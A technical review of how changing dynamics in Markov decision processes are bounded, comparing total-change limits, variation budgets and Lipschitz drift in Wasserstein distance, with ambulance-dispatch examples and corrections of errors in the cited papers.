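# Limits on how much the dynamics of a Markov decision process may change: total change in transition probabilities and Lipschitz drift over time

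## Decision processes, changing dynamics and two ways to measure the change

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of making a sequence of decisions in an environment that responds partly by chance. Engineers use MDPs to plan for vehicles, medical treatment and emergency services. The MDP is also the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by collecting rewards. The chance that an action in a given situation leads to a given outcome often changes over time, although textbooks usually treat it as fixed. When it changes, a program learns under one set of chances and runs under another, and nobody can guarantee much about its performance without a limit on how much the two sets differ.

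Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, give the example of a city that positions its ambulances before accidents happen. The city trains a policy, a rule for choosing where the ambulances should wait. If unexpected congestion then slows the roads, the policy may send ambulances to the wrong places, but first responders cannot stop work while the city trains a new one. Retraining is slow even on toy problems. For the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, Pettet and colleagues needed 430 seconds to update a neural network that estimates how good each action is, and 31,800 seconds (almost nine hours) to update AlphaZero, a system that combines a neural network with a look-ahead search, even though neither run started from scratch. So for some time after the change, the city has only the old policy or something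 built on top of it.

### The parts of the model

A state describes the situation at the moment of decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Emergency Response* (2023) says a state should include, among other things, the number of available responders and the expected demand. For positioning, it must also include each ambulance's location. An action is a choice available to the decision-maker. *Hierarchical Planning for Dynamic Resource Allocation in Smart and Connected Communities* (Pettet, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) separates two kinds of action in emergency work: dispatching an ambulance to an incident that has occurred, and sending ambulances to depots in anticipation of later incidents. In the congestion example, an action assigns the free ambulances to depots. Both kinds of action have delayed effects. For example, dispatching the closest ambulance does not always give the shortest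 response times in the long run, because that ambulance is then unavailable when the next call comes.

The transition function P(s'|s,a), also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. For an ambulance service, this includes the chance that an ambulance sent across town has arrived by the next decision, and the chance that a new call has come in meanwhile. Congestion changes the dynamics even though the depots, the ambulances and the aims of the service stay the same.

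"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the process got there. This is a simplification for ambulances, because one that has driven for ten minutes is usually closer to arriving than one that has just left, and a list of positions and destinations may not capture this. Mukhopadhyay, Pettet and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Decision-Theoretic Pipeline for Responder Dispatch*, therefore model dispatch in Nashville as a semi-Markov process, in which the time between states has its own probability distribution. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Coordination for Emergency Responder Stationing* (2024) treats the movement of ambulances between depots as an MDP in continuous time, with data from Nashville and Seattle. The mathematics of changing dynamics is easier with equal time steps, which Lecarpentier and Rachelson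 (2019) assume in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

The reward r(s,a) is a number that scores each step. A city might use the fraction of calls that its ambulances reach within a target time, so every reward lies between 0 and 1. A policy π assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action. In the example, it determines the drivers' orders from the ambulances' current positions and the expected demand.

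Two functions measure how good a policy is, and the definitions here follow Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. The state value is the expected sum of rewards from state s onward under policy π, with a discount factor γ (at least 0 and below 1) that shrinks later rewards:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

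The action value Q^π(s,a) is the same expected sum when the first action is a, whatever π would have chosen, and π takes over afterwards. One can write it as the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state:

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V^π(s'), summed over the next states s'.

Suppose an ambulance stands at the northern depot and the question is whether to move it south. Moving earns 0.5 in the coming step. With probability 0.9 the ambulance arrives by the next decision, in a state worth 8, and otherwise it is still on the road, in a state worth 5. With γ = 0.9 the action value is 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5) = 7.43. If leaving it in the north has an action value of 7, moving is better. But should the chance of arrival fall below about 0.74, staying put becomes the better choice, and a policy that still orders the move is making a mistake. (The sum keeps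 the values 8 and 5 fixed. In a real city they would change too, since they rest on the same transition function.)

When the dynamics stay fixed, at least one policy that chooses actions based only on the state is optimal from every state. Lecarpentier and Rachelson point out that this fails once the dynamics depend on time. For example, the best place for an ambulance may then differ between two moments even if the state is the same.

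### Discounting and the effective horizon

A reward k steps in the future is multiplied by γ^k. A constant reward of 1 at every step therefore has a total value of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), and with rewards between 0 and 1 no state can have a higher value. Chen and colleagues call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, because it is proportional to the half-life of a reward, the number of steps after which it has lost half its value. At γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is 10 steps and the half-life is about 6.6. At γ = 0.99, which Pettet and colleagues use for their search, they are 100 and about 69.

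For a service that decides every minute, γ = 0.99 means planning on a scale of a hundred minutes, though rewards beyond the hundredth step still carry a bit more than a third of the total weight. The horizon matters for changed dynamics because an error in the transition function affects later decisions too. An ambulance that arrives late leaves a worse position for the next decision, where the probabilities are wrong again, and a larger γ gives weight to more of these steps.

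### Three distances between probability distributions

A transition function gives a probability distribution over next states for each pair of state and action. To limit how much the function may change, we first need a distance between two such distributions, p and q.

The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences, Σ |p(s') − q(s')|. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no outcome in common. The total variation distance is half the L1 distance. It equals the share of probability that one must move to turn p into q, and also the largest difference between p and q in the probability of any single event. Gibbs and Su (2002) mention in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* that some authors define total variation as twice this quantity, so numbers from two papers are directly comparable only if both use the same convention.

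The Wasserstein distance W1 also counts how far the probability has to travel. Imagine p as a pile of sand and q as the shape one wants. Among all plans for moving the sand, W1 is the smallest possible average distance travelled, where sand that stays in place counts as travelling zero. In symbols,

W1(p,q) = min E[d(X,Y)],

where d is a distance between states and the minimum runs over all ways of pairing a random X drawn from p with a random Y drawn from q.

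An ambulance is driving to a depot along a straight road. The table gives the probabilities of its location at the next decision, in training and under two different changes to the dynamics.

| Position at the next decision | At training | Short delay | Long delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the depot | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 km short of it | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 10 km short of it | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| L1 distance from training | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
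| Total variation from training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| W1 from training | 0 km | 0.3 km | 3 km |

For the short delay, the probability of being at the depot falls by 0.3 and the probability of being 1 km short rises by 0.3. The L1 distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and total variation is 0.3. Turning the old distribution into the new one means moving 0.3 of the probability over 1 km, so W1 is 0.3 km. For the long delay, the same 0.3 moves 10 km from the depot. L1 and total variation stay the same because neither formula includes the distance between positions, while W1 is ten times larger, at 3 km.

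Lecarpentier and Rachelson give this reason for choosing W1. They also object to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure in statistics, because it is infinite when two distributions share no outcomes. It can be infinite even when they share some. In the long delay, the ambulance may end up in a place that had probability zero at training, which is enough to make the divergence of the new distribution from the old one infinite.

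Gibbs and Su prove that, on a finite set of states, W1 is at least the total variation times the smallest distance between two distinct states, and at most the total variation times the largest. In the table those distances are 1 km and 10 km, so a total variation of 0.3 permits any W1 from 0.3 km to 3 km, and the two delays give these two extremes. With infinitely many states, the lower limit can be zero. Suppose the state records an exact coordinate, and an ambulance that was certain to stop at one point is now certain to stop a metre further on. The L1 distance is then 2, the largest possible, while W1 is 0.001 km.

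W1 is not the better distance in general, because someone has to choose a distance between states before it can be used. Kilometres are an obvious choice for positions on a road. But a state of the ambulance service also includes waiting calls and busy crews, and it is not obvious how many kilometres one waiting call should count for. W1 depends on that choice, whereas L1 requires neither a distance between states nor units. The simplest choice is to set the distance between any two different states to 1, which makes W1 equal to total variation, as Peyré and Cuturi (2018) note in *Computational Optimal Transport*.

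Gibbs and Su also give a second way to write both distances, which is closer to what a decision-maker cares about. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each next state, and compare its average under p with its average under q. The L1 distance is the largest gap between these averages for any h with values between −1 and 1. W1 is the largest gap for any h that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. In an MDP, the relevant function is the value V of the next state, because its average enters the action value. L1 therefore suits cases where we know only the range of the values. W1 can be much more informative if nearby states have similar values, but misleading if they don't. For example, an ambulance 1 km short of the depot may be on the wrong side of a closed bridge, and a W1 of 0.3 km would then be small even though the loss in value was large.

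### How far and how fast

We can use this distance to measure how far the dynamics have moved since training, or how fast they are moving. In their paper on *NS-Gym*, a software toolkit for testing programs in changing environments, Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find the same division in recent research. Some researchers study an agent that must adapt to a single change, and others study environments that may change continuously. One case they describe is the one the ambulance service faces, where the agent knows exactly what has changed but may not have time to train a new policy.

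Pettet and colleagues cap the total change in transition probabilities, measured as the L1 distance between those at training and those at execution, and leave open how they changed in between. Lecarpentier and Rachelson cap the W1 distance per unit of time, so more change is possible the longer one waits. They also let rewards drift, whereas Pettet and colleagues change only the transition function. The choice of distance is separate from the choice between capping the total change and capping its rate, so one could also cap the rate in total variation or the total change in W1.

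Neither quantity determines the other. A total variation of 0.3 since training may have built up over 300 steps, at 0.001 a step, or occurred in a single step. A cap on speed gives a cap on the total only if the elapsed time is known, and after a long time that cap may be too loose to be useful. The total change can also be small even when the dynamics have changed quickly. If a city trained its policy on night-time traffic, the dynamics may have returned to where they started by the following night, with a total change near zero, despite changing quickly during the two rush hours in between.

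Both sides use traffic as an example. Lecarpentier and Rachelson hold that realistic environments change slowly, and they name vehicle routing in dynamic congestion as a problem that suits their model. Pettet and colleagues object that some events change the dynamics abruptly and by a large amount, and their example is a city with unexpected congestion. Both can be right about some roads. Whether a change is gradual also depends on the time between decisions. A jam that takes an hour to build up is gradual for a dispatcher who decides every minute, but sudden for a planner who moves the ambulances once an hour.

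## Limits on the total change in transition probabilities

Pettet and colleagues write P₀ for the transition function at training and P_t for the one at some later moment t, when the old policy is still in use. Their cap on the total change requires that

Σ |P_t(s'|s,a) − P₀(s'|s,a)| ≤ η, summed over the next states s', for every state s and every action a.

Pettet and colleagues call a process that meets this condition a transition-bounded non-stationary MDP (T-NSMDP), and η is its total-change limit. The left side is an L1 distance that never exceeds 2, so the condition restricts change only when η < 2. The condition applies only at time t, so the dynamics may have been further from P₀ at some earlier time.

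Pettet and colleagues describe η in words as a bound on the change "cumulated over all states" and actions, but their formula bounds the change for each pair of state and action separately. Suppose a city's model has 1,000 such pairs, and congestion moves the distribution of each by 0.1. Under the formula, η = 0.1 is enough, whereas a bound on the cumulated change would have to be at least 100. Pettet and colleagues apply the bound to each pair in a footnote to their worked example and in the proof of their first theorem, which limits how far the best action values can move. The theorem would also hold if the cumulated change were at most η, since no single pair could then change by more than η. But a reader who takes η = 0.1 as a bound on the cumulated change will badly underestimate how much change the theorem covers.

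Since the limit has to hold for the worst state-action pair, one altered pair can determine η. Suppose a bridge closes, and an ambulance that would certainly have crossed it now certainly stays on the near side. The L1 distance for that state and action is 2, so η must be 2, whether all the other roads in the city have changed or none have. This value is reasonable if the old policy sends ambulances over the bridge every day, but very pessimistic if it never does.

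### Frozen Lake

To show how one computes η, Pettet and colleagues use Frozen Lake, a small puzzle from the OpenAI Gym collection of test environments. An agent has to cross a grid of ice cells from a start to a goal without falling into a hole, and its four actions are the four directions. At training the ice has good grip, so the agent always moves where it intends to. Later the ice becomes slippery. The agent then moves in the intended direction with probability 1/3, and in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 1/3. The L1 distance is

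|1/3 − 1| + |1/3 − 0| + |1/3 − 0| = 4/3,

and total variation is 2/3, the share of probability that has left the intended cell.

More generally, if the agent moves as intended with probability p and slips to either side equally often, the intended cell loses probability 1 − p and the two side cells together gain 1 − p, so the distance is 2(1 − p). The distance can be smaller at the edge of the grid. With p = 1/3, for example, an agent in a corner may push against one edge and slip against the other, so that it stays in place in two of the three outcomes and the distance is only 2/3. But η must be at least the largest distance on the map, which is still 4/3.

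Pettet and colleagues use eight degrees of slipperiness in their experiments and list an η for each in an appendix. Six of the eight η values do not match the probabilities listed next to them.

| Probability of the intended direction | Probability of each side | η as listed | η recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.2 | 0.133 |
| 0.833 | 0.083 | 0.4 | 0.333 |
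| 0.733 | 0.133 | 0.6 | 0.533 |
| 0.633 | 0.183 | 0.8 | 0.733 |
| 0.533 | 0.233 | 1.0 | 0.933 |
| 0.433 | 0.283 | 1.2 | 1.133 |
| 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.333 | 1.333 |

The six wrong values are all too high by 0.067, probably because the two lists start from opposite ends. The probabilities go up from 0.333 in steps of 0.1, while the listed η goes up from 0 in steps of 0.2. These step sizes correspond, but a probability of 0.333 gives an η of 1.333, which is not a multiple of 0.2, so the lists don't quite match. An η of exactly 0.2 requires a lake where the agent moves as intended with probability 0.9.

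This does little harm to the results. A cap that is too high is still a valid cap, and each score belongs to a set of probabilities whatever η stands beside it. But anyone who plots the scores against η should use the last column, particularly at the low end, where the listed 0.2 is half as large again as the correct 0.133. (There is also a slip in the main results table, which labels the unchanged lake with three probabilities of 1.000. The appendix has the right ones.)

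Pettet and colleagues give no η for their other three environments, but we can calculate it for one of them, Cliff Walking. The agent walks along the top of a cliff, and a slipperiness of 0.1 means that any move other than down has a 0.1 probability of ending in the cell below. The probability of reaching the intended cell therefore falls by 0.1 and that of reaching the cell below rises by 0.1, so η = 0.2. Slipperiness settings of 0.2 and 0.3 give η = 0.4 and 0.6.

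The limit does not separate small changes from large ones in one of the main experiments by Pettet and colleagues, which varies the strength of gravity in the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The cart and pole move deterministically, so each action leads to exactly one next state. Changing gravity shifts that state slightly unless the pole is exactly upright. As with the ambulance that stops a metre further on, the L1 distance is then 2, whether gravity rises from 9.8 to 9.81 or to 500. Yet the old policy balanced the pole just as long at 20 as at 9.8, and failed almost at once at 50. Strictly speaking, the definition does not cover this task, since it assumes a finite set of states and the pole's angle can take infinitely many values.

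### Staying near a base MDP

Pettet and colleagues present the limit as a new approach. They mention older work by Satia and Lave (1973), who confined the transition probabilities to a set chosen in advance, but don't cite the researchers who had already used almost the same condition. Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, attribute that condition to Kalmár and colleagues (1998) and Szita and colleagues (2002), who studied what they called ε-MDPs. An ε-MDP is a sequence of MDPs that differ only in their transition functions, all of which lie within a distance ε of one fixed transition function, that of the base MDP. Csáji and Monostori define this distance as the largest L1 distance over all state-action pairs. The condition is then the formula of Pettet and colleagues with the base MDP's transition function in place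 of P₀, except that it must hold at every step.

The base MDP need not be the one used to train the policy. It may be a sort of average that the real dynamics never match exactly, as when small random disturbances alter the probabilities at every step. The dynamics at training and at execution may then differ from the base in opposite directions, which puts them up to 2ε apart. So a city that knows only that its roads form an ε-MDP has to set η = 2ε, unless it trained the policy on the base MDP itself.

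Lecarpentier and Rachelson describe this work differently. In their account, Szita and colleagues limit the distance between the transition functions of "subsequent decision epochs", in "slowly changing environments". Most readers will take this as a cap on the change from one step to the next, but the definition compares every step with the same base. A cap of 0.01 from one step to the next would let the dynamics travel the full distance of 2 in 200 steps. In an ε-MDP with ε = 0.01, no two moments are ever more than 0.02 apart, however long one waits. Nor does the change have to be slow, because the dynamics may jump from one side of the permitted region to the other at every step. (Lecarpentier and Rachelson describe the work of Csáji and Monostori correctly, as a process that varies in the neighbourhood of a reference.)

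Csáji and Monostori extend the idea in two ways. They let the costs change as well, by up to δ, and they require both limits to hold only in the long run:

lim sup ‖p − p_t‖ ≤ ε and lim sup ‖g − g_t‖ ≤ δ as t grows,

where p and g are the transition and cost functions of the base MDP. They call the result an (ε,δ)-MDP. Their motivating example is a factory schedule. How long a task takes depends on how tired the workers are, on their mood and on the quality of the materials, and a model that included all of this would be too large to solve. One can leave these factors out and treat their effects as small changes to a simpler model.

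A limit that holds only in the long run allows any finite number of large deviations. This suits the study of where a learning method ends up, but it is not much use to an ambulance service. Suppose the roads are clear during training, jammed for one week in March, and clear forever after. This is an (ε,δ)-MDP with ε = 0 and δ = 0, so the limit doesn't restrict how much the transition probabilities change during that week. The T-NSMDP limit does, with whatever η the jam requires.

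What Csáji and Monostori guarantee also concerns learning. They consider methods such as Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action value and adjusts it a little after every step. In an (ε,δ)-MDP the estimates need not converge, since the right answer keeps moving. But if the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate, then with probability one the estimates end up within a distance κ of the optimal values of the base MDP, where

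κ = 4d/(1−γ) and d = εγG/(1−γ)² + δ/(1−γ),

and G is the largest absolute cost in the base MDP. As ε and δ go to zero, so does κ, and one recovers the usual result that Q-learning converges.

For realistic amounts of change, κ is very large. If γ = 0.9, costs are between 0 and 1, δ = 0 and ε = 0.2, then d = 0.2 × 0.9/0.01 = 18 and κ = 4 × 18/0.1 = 720, although no action value can exceed 10. For κ to fall below 10, ε would have to be less than about 0.0028. The theorem therefore shows that small changes have small effects in the long run, but it gives a useful number only when the changes are tiny.

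Csáji and Monostori also show that a learner's estimates can go well outside the range of the correct answers. In their example, the correct answer alternates between 1 and −1, and each update moves the estimate past the current answer to a point 10% closer to it than before. Starting from 0, the estimate goes to 1.9, then to −3.61, then to about 5.15, and eventually swings between roughly −19 and 19. They chose the update rule to produce this behavior, and they prove that the swings stay bounded. But the example shows that keeping the environment within a small region isn't enough to keep a learner's estimates there.

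### Variation budgets

Another way to limit the total is to add up every change along the way. For a run of T steps, the variation in the transition probabilities is

V^p = Σ max over (s,a) of Σ |P_{t+1}(s'|s,a) − P_t(s'|s,a)|,

where the inner sum runs over next states and the outer sum over the steps t = 1 to T − 1. A cap on this sum is a variation budget. The budget is like the reading on a car's odometer, while η is like the distance from home.

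Suppose congestion moves the transition probabilities by 0.2 every morning and clears completely every evening. Each day uses 0.4 of the budget, 0.2 in each direction, so ten days use 4. But the dynamics are never more than 0.2 from where they started, so η = 0.2 covers the whole period. Conversely, a budget always implies a limit on total change. If the dynamics have used a budget of V since training, the transition probabilities for any state-action pair have moved by at most V. This limit is informative when V = 0.1 but not when V = 4, because the L1 distance between two probability distributions never exceeds 2.

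The budget also depends on whether roads change together or one after another, because only the largest change counts at each step. If 100 pairs of state and action all shift by 0.2 in the same step, they use 0.2 of the budget. If they shift one at a time over 100 steps, they use 20. The final transition probabilities are the same, and η is 0.2 either way. So a jam that spreads from street to street uses more of the budget than a storm that slows every street at once, even though an old policy is left with the same roads.

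### Guarantees for an agent that keeps learning

Budgets are common in research on regret, which is the reward a learner misses compared with the best possible behaviour. Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that starts without knowing the rewards or the transition probabilities and learns as it goes. Both may change over time, gradually or abruptly. There is no discounting. The regret after T steps is the highest expected total reward that any policy could achieve, including policies that change over time, minus what the agent actually collected. Ortner and colleagues prove that with high probability it is at most

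Õ(V^(1/3) T^(2/3) D S √A).

Here V is the variation in transition probabilities plus the corresponding sum for mean rewards, S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The diameter D is an upper limit, at every moment, on the expected time to get from any state to any other under the quickest policy for that pair. The tilde on the O means that the expression leaves out logarithmic factors as well as constants.

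Their algorithm is a version of UCRL, an earlier method for MDPs that stay fixed. It estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from data, works out which MDPs are plausible given those estimates, and follows the policy that would be best in the most favourable of them. To allow for change, Ortner and colleagues widen the range of plausible MDPs and make the agent discard its data and restart from time to time. The i-th phase between restarts lasts about i²/V² steps, so the agent restarts more often when V is larger.

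If V stays fixed while T grows, the regret bound per step falls like T^(−1/3), so the agent has to run eight times as long to halve it. If the dynamics keep changing at a steady rate, V grows in proportion to T and the bound per step does not fall. An earlier bound by Jaksch and colleagues (2010) uses the number of abrupt changes instead of V. That bound becomes useless when the dynamics change slightly at every step, even though V may still be small.

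The full bound also has a factor of 74 and a logarithm under the square root. Suppose a problem the size of a small Frozen Lake, with 9 states and 4 actions, has D = 10 and V = 4, and the bound may fail with probability 0.05. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the regret can never exceed T, but the bound only falls below T after about 3 × 10^16 steps. This makes it unsuitable as a forecast for a real service. Researchers mostly care about how regret grows, though, and the bound's growth rate in T and V is the best possible.

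A more basic problem for a city with an old policy is that the guarantee covers only an agent that keeps collecting data and computing new policies. Suppose the dynamics change once, which uses at most 2 units of the budget, and the old policy then earns 0.1 less reward per step than the best policy would. After T steps the loss is 0.1 × T, and it keeps growing for as long as the city uses the old policy. The small budget helps only once the service has time to learn again, and Pettet and colleagues are concerned with the period before that.

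The bound of Ortner and colleagues requires the agent to know in advance the true variation within each phase between restarts. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, point this out and offer an algorithm that needs only the two budgets for the whole run, B_r for rewards and B_p for transitions. Instead of restarting, the agent uses only its most recent W steps of data. They found that if the agent simply pools data from moments with different dynamics, it may conclude that some states are almost impossible to reach. The diameter of the MDP it estimates can then be as large as W, even if the true diameter is small at every moment. They solve this by widening the set of transition functions the agent considers plausible, so that it includes some that make it easy to travel between states.

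Their regret bound is Õ(D (B_r + B_p)^(1/4) S^(2/3) A^(1/2) T^(3/4)). They measure regret against a slightly different standard, the best long-run average reward in the MDP at each moment. The algorithm needs less information in exchange for a higher power of T. At a million steps, T^(3/4) is about 31,600 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. By adding a second algorithm that tunes the first during the run, they get the same bound without knowing the budgets.

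Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, show how much room for improvement is left. They prove that without further assumptions, every learner must sometimes suffer a regret of at least order S^(1/3) A^(1/3) V^(1/3) D^(2/3) T^(2/3). Ortner and colleagues therefore have the best possible powers of V and T, but their powers of S, A and D are higher than this lower limit. (The comparison table in Mao and colleagues gives S^(2/3) for the bound of Ortner and colleagues, but the theorem itself has S.)

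Mao and colleagues get closer to the limit when the run is divided into episodes of H steps. Their algorithm updates action values directly, without estimating transition probabilities, and restarts on a schedule. Its regret is at most Õ(S^(1/3) A^(1/3) V^(1/3) H T^(2/3)), which exceeds the lower limit for this setting only by a factor of H^(1/3). This algorithm requires the budget as an input, and a version that runs without it has an extra term of order H^(3/4) T^(3/4). They also report that Wei and Luo (2021) later achieved T^(2/3) without using the budget, but with H^(5/3) in place of H and a complicated algorithm that needs a lot of memory.

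Their budget instead compares each step of an episode with the same step of the next episode, and puts no limit on how much the dynamics differ between two steps of the same episode. If an episode is a day, a rush hour that comes at eight every morning uses no budget. The ten days of congestion that added 4 to the total change in the earlier example would add nothing here. Only departures from the daily pattern count, such as an unexpected jam. But a learner can exploit this only if its policy depends on the time of day, as the policies of Mao and colleagues do. An old policy that depends only on the state could still do badly every morning.

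Dam's 2025 conference paper, *Optimal Regret Bounds via Low-Rank Structured Variation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, tries to get regret below T^(2/3) by assuming that most of the change in the dynamics follows a small number K of patterns. The rest consists of occasional local shocks, which account for at most a fraction δ_B of the transition budget. One example is rain on a road network. One set of numbers describes which roads the rain affects, another describes where the probability moves, such as towards slower lanes, and a single number tracks the strength of the storm over time. Apart from the shocks, the matrix of changes therefore has low rank, and an agent can learn a few patterns instead of treating every state-action pair separately.

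Dam describes the resulting regret as growing like √T, which at a million steps would be 1,000 instead of 10,000. This does not contradict the lower limit of Mao and colleagues, because that limit is for changes without such structure. The full bound is

Õ(√(SAT) + DS√(AT) + L·B_r + D·L·B_p + DS√(A·B_p) + D·δ_B·B_p + D√(KT)),

plus a term for approximate planning, where L is the greatest number of steps for which the agent keeps the same policy. Only some of these terms grow like √T. The term D·L·B_p does so only if L times B_p grows no faster than √T. With a million steps and B_p = 4, the agent would have to reconsider its policy at least every 250 steps to keep L·B_p down to 1,000. If congestion returns every day, B_p grows in proportion to T, and so does this term, even if the agent computes a new policy at every step. The √T rate is therefore a result about dynamics that change little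 in total, as well as along few patterns. Dam reports no experiments, and he does not test whether real traffic changes in this way.

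## Lipschitz limits on how fast the dynamics drift

Lecarpentier and Rachelson limit the rate of change instead of the total. They require that

W1(p_t(·|s,a), p_t'(·|s,a)) ≤ L_p |t − t'|, for every state s, every action a and every pair of times t and t',

where p_t is the transition function at time t. They put a matching limit on rewards, |r_t(s,a,s') − r_t'(s,a,s')| ≤ L_r |t − t'|, where the reward may also depend on the next state s'. Mathematicians call a function Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Here the input is time, and L_p and L_r are the multiples. Lecarpentier and Rachelson call a process that meets both conditions an (L_p, L_r)-LC-NSMDP, for Lipschitz-continuous non-stationary MDP.

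L_p is a speed, measured in kilometres per minute if the distance between states is in kilometres and time is in minutes. If L_p = 0.1 for the ambulance that during training was almost certain to reach its depot, the short delay, which lies 0.3 km from the training distribution, can develop in 3 minutes. The long delay lies 3 km away and needs at least 30 minutes, even though both delays are at an L1 distance of 0.6 from the training distribution. After 3 minutes, the probability of being 10 km short of the depot is at most about 0.03.

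With equal time steps, it is enough to check the Lipschitz condition between consecutive steps. If no single step moves the dynamics by more than L_p, ten steps cannot move them by more than 10 L_p. Lecarpentier and Rachelson point out that the steps have to correspond to real time. A limit of 0.1 km per minute is a limit of 6 km per step for a planner who decides once an hour. Because time is discrete, even a sudden jump satisfies the condition for a large enough L_p, so the condition restricts the dynamics only once L_p is fixed.

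### Why slow change, and why W1

Lecarpentier and Rachelson claim that real environments change slowly, and argue that a chaotic one would be too hard to plan for. The difficulty of planning is a good reason to study slow change first, but it isn't evidence about how road conditions change.

Lecarpentier's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2020), illustrates gradual change with a self-driving car on a road that slowly fills up or empties. Its opening example also includes abrupt change, since currents push a boat slowly off course and gusts of wind may push it abruptly in any direction. A separate chapter treats abrupt change with a different method, in which the agent learns again from scratch after each change but reuses what it knew before if the new data look similar.

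W1 measures how far probability moves and L1 does not, and this difference matters more for a limit on speed than for a limit on total change. Suppose a boat is certain to land at a particular point, a current shifts that point by one metre every minute, and the state records the exact position. The L1 change is already 2, its maximum, after one minute, so an L1 speed limit could not distinguish this slow drift from a much faster one. In W1, the drift is one metre per minute.

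### How fast the expected reward can change

For planning, one usually needs the expected reward R_t(s,a), the average of r_t(s,a,s') over next states. It can change because the rewards change, or because probability moves to next states with different rewards. The first theorem of Lecarpentier and Rachelson, which they call Property 1, is that R_t changes by at most

L_R = L_r + L_p

per unit of time. The formula adds a distance per minute to a reward per minute, which is already suspicious. If the city measures its roads in metres instead of kilometres, L_p becomes a thousand times larger and L_R grows with it, though no reward has changed.

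The mistake is in the part of the proof that deals with moving probability. This part of the change in expected reward is

Σ r_t(s,a,s') [p_t(s'|s,a) − p_t'(s'|s,a)], summed over next states.

W1 is the largest gap between the two averages of any function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. So the sum is at most W1 if the reward is such a function of the next state. Lecarpentier and Rachelson justify the step by saying that r is bounded, but they assume only that rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a bounded function can still jump between neighbouring states.

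Lecarpentier repeats the proof in his thesis and adds that any bounded function is bounded above by a function that does change slowly. This is true, since r never exceeds the constant 1, but replacing r with a larger function can make the sum smaller, because the term in square brackets is negative for some next states. With the constant 1 in place of r, the sum is always zero, so the argument, if valid, would prove that a change in transition probabilities can never affect the expected reward.

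The formula can be far off. For example, an ambulance earns a reward of 1 if it stops at the edge of a quay and −1 if it stops a metre further on, in the water. If braking now is certain to stop it at the first point, and braking a minute later is certain to stop it at the second, then W1 between the two outcomes is 0.001 km. L_p = 0.001 is therefore enough, and L_r can be zero because the reward at each point stays the same. Property 1 permits the expected reward to fall by 0.001, but it falls by 2.

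The repair is simple. If the reward changes by at most K per unit of distance between next states, the same proof gives L_R = L_r + K·L_p, and the units now match. On a finite set of states, K is at most the range of the rewards divided by the smallest distance between two states. So the original formula holds on a grid whose cells are at least 1 apart if all rewards lie between 0 and 1. With rewards from −1 to 1, K may be 2. (Lecarpentier and Rachelson repeat the faulty step in their bound on how much a policy's value can differ between two snapshots, where the missing factor can be larger.)

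### From a snapshot to a forecast

A snapshot is the stationary MDP obtained by freezing the dynamics and rewards at one moment. Lecarpentier and Rachelson assume that the agent gets an exact snapshot before each decision but knows nothing about later snapshots beyond the limits L_p and L_r. One case they have in mind is a glider, where clouds show where the air is rising now, but it is hard to tell where it will rise in ten minutes. Lecarpentier makes the same argument for traffic, whose current density is easy to find.

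The assumption is stronger than it sounds for an ambulance service, because someone has to turn a map of current traffic speeds into a transition function before every decision. Still, it explains why Lecarpentier and Rachelson plan from a model instead of learning from experience. The agent experiences each moment only once. Its old data describe dynamics that no longer hold, and it has no data from the future.

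An agent that plans with the snapshot alone finds the best action for a world in which nothing changes after t₀. If it also knows L_p, it can account for the ways the dynamics could change. For each state and action, the distribution at a later time t must lie in a ball of radius L_p|t − t₀|, measured in W1 distance, around the snapshot's distribution. The radius is zero for the action the agent takes now, L_p for the next one and 10 L_p for the one ten steps from now.

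The forecast gets vaguer the further ahead the agent looks, and how much this matters depends on the discount factor. If we weight the step k steps ahead by γ^k, the average step is γ/(1−γ) steps ahead, which is 9 steps at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. For a dispatcher who decides every minute with L_p = 0.1 km per minute, the average radius is 0.9 km or 9.9 km. A radius of 9.9 km is exactly enough to turn the ambulance that almost always reached its depot into one that is certain to be 10 km short, so a limit that seems strict over one minute excludes little over a long horizon.

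### Risk-Averse Tree Search

Lecarpentier and Rachelson use the forecast in a planning method called Risk-Averse Tree Search (RATS). It chooses the action that would turn out best if the environment always changed in the worst permitted way. RATS works like a chess program that plans for the strongest reply to every move, with changes to the dynamics as the replies.

Before each decision, the agent takes a new snapshot and builds a tree of possible futures from its current state. The tree alternates between decision nodes and chance nodes. A decision node represents a state at a certain time and has one branch for each action. A chance node represents a state, a time and an action, and has one branch for each possible next state. The tree stops at a fixed depth, and the agent works backwards from the leaves.

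1. At the end of a branch, the agent uses an estimate of how good the state is. If the process has ended there, no estimate of later rewards is necessary.
2. At a chance node, it takes the lowest value that any permitted dynamics and rewards would give: the minimum of R(s,a) + γ Σ p(s') V(s'), where V(s') is the value of the decision node below.
3. At a decision node, it takes the value of the best action.
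4. At the top, it carries out the best action, observes the new state and starts again with a new snapshot.

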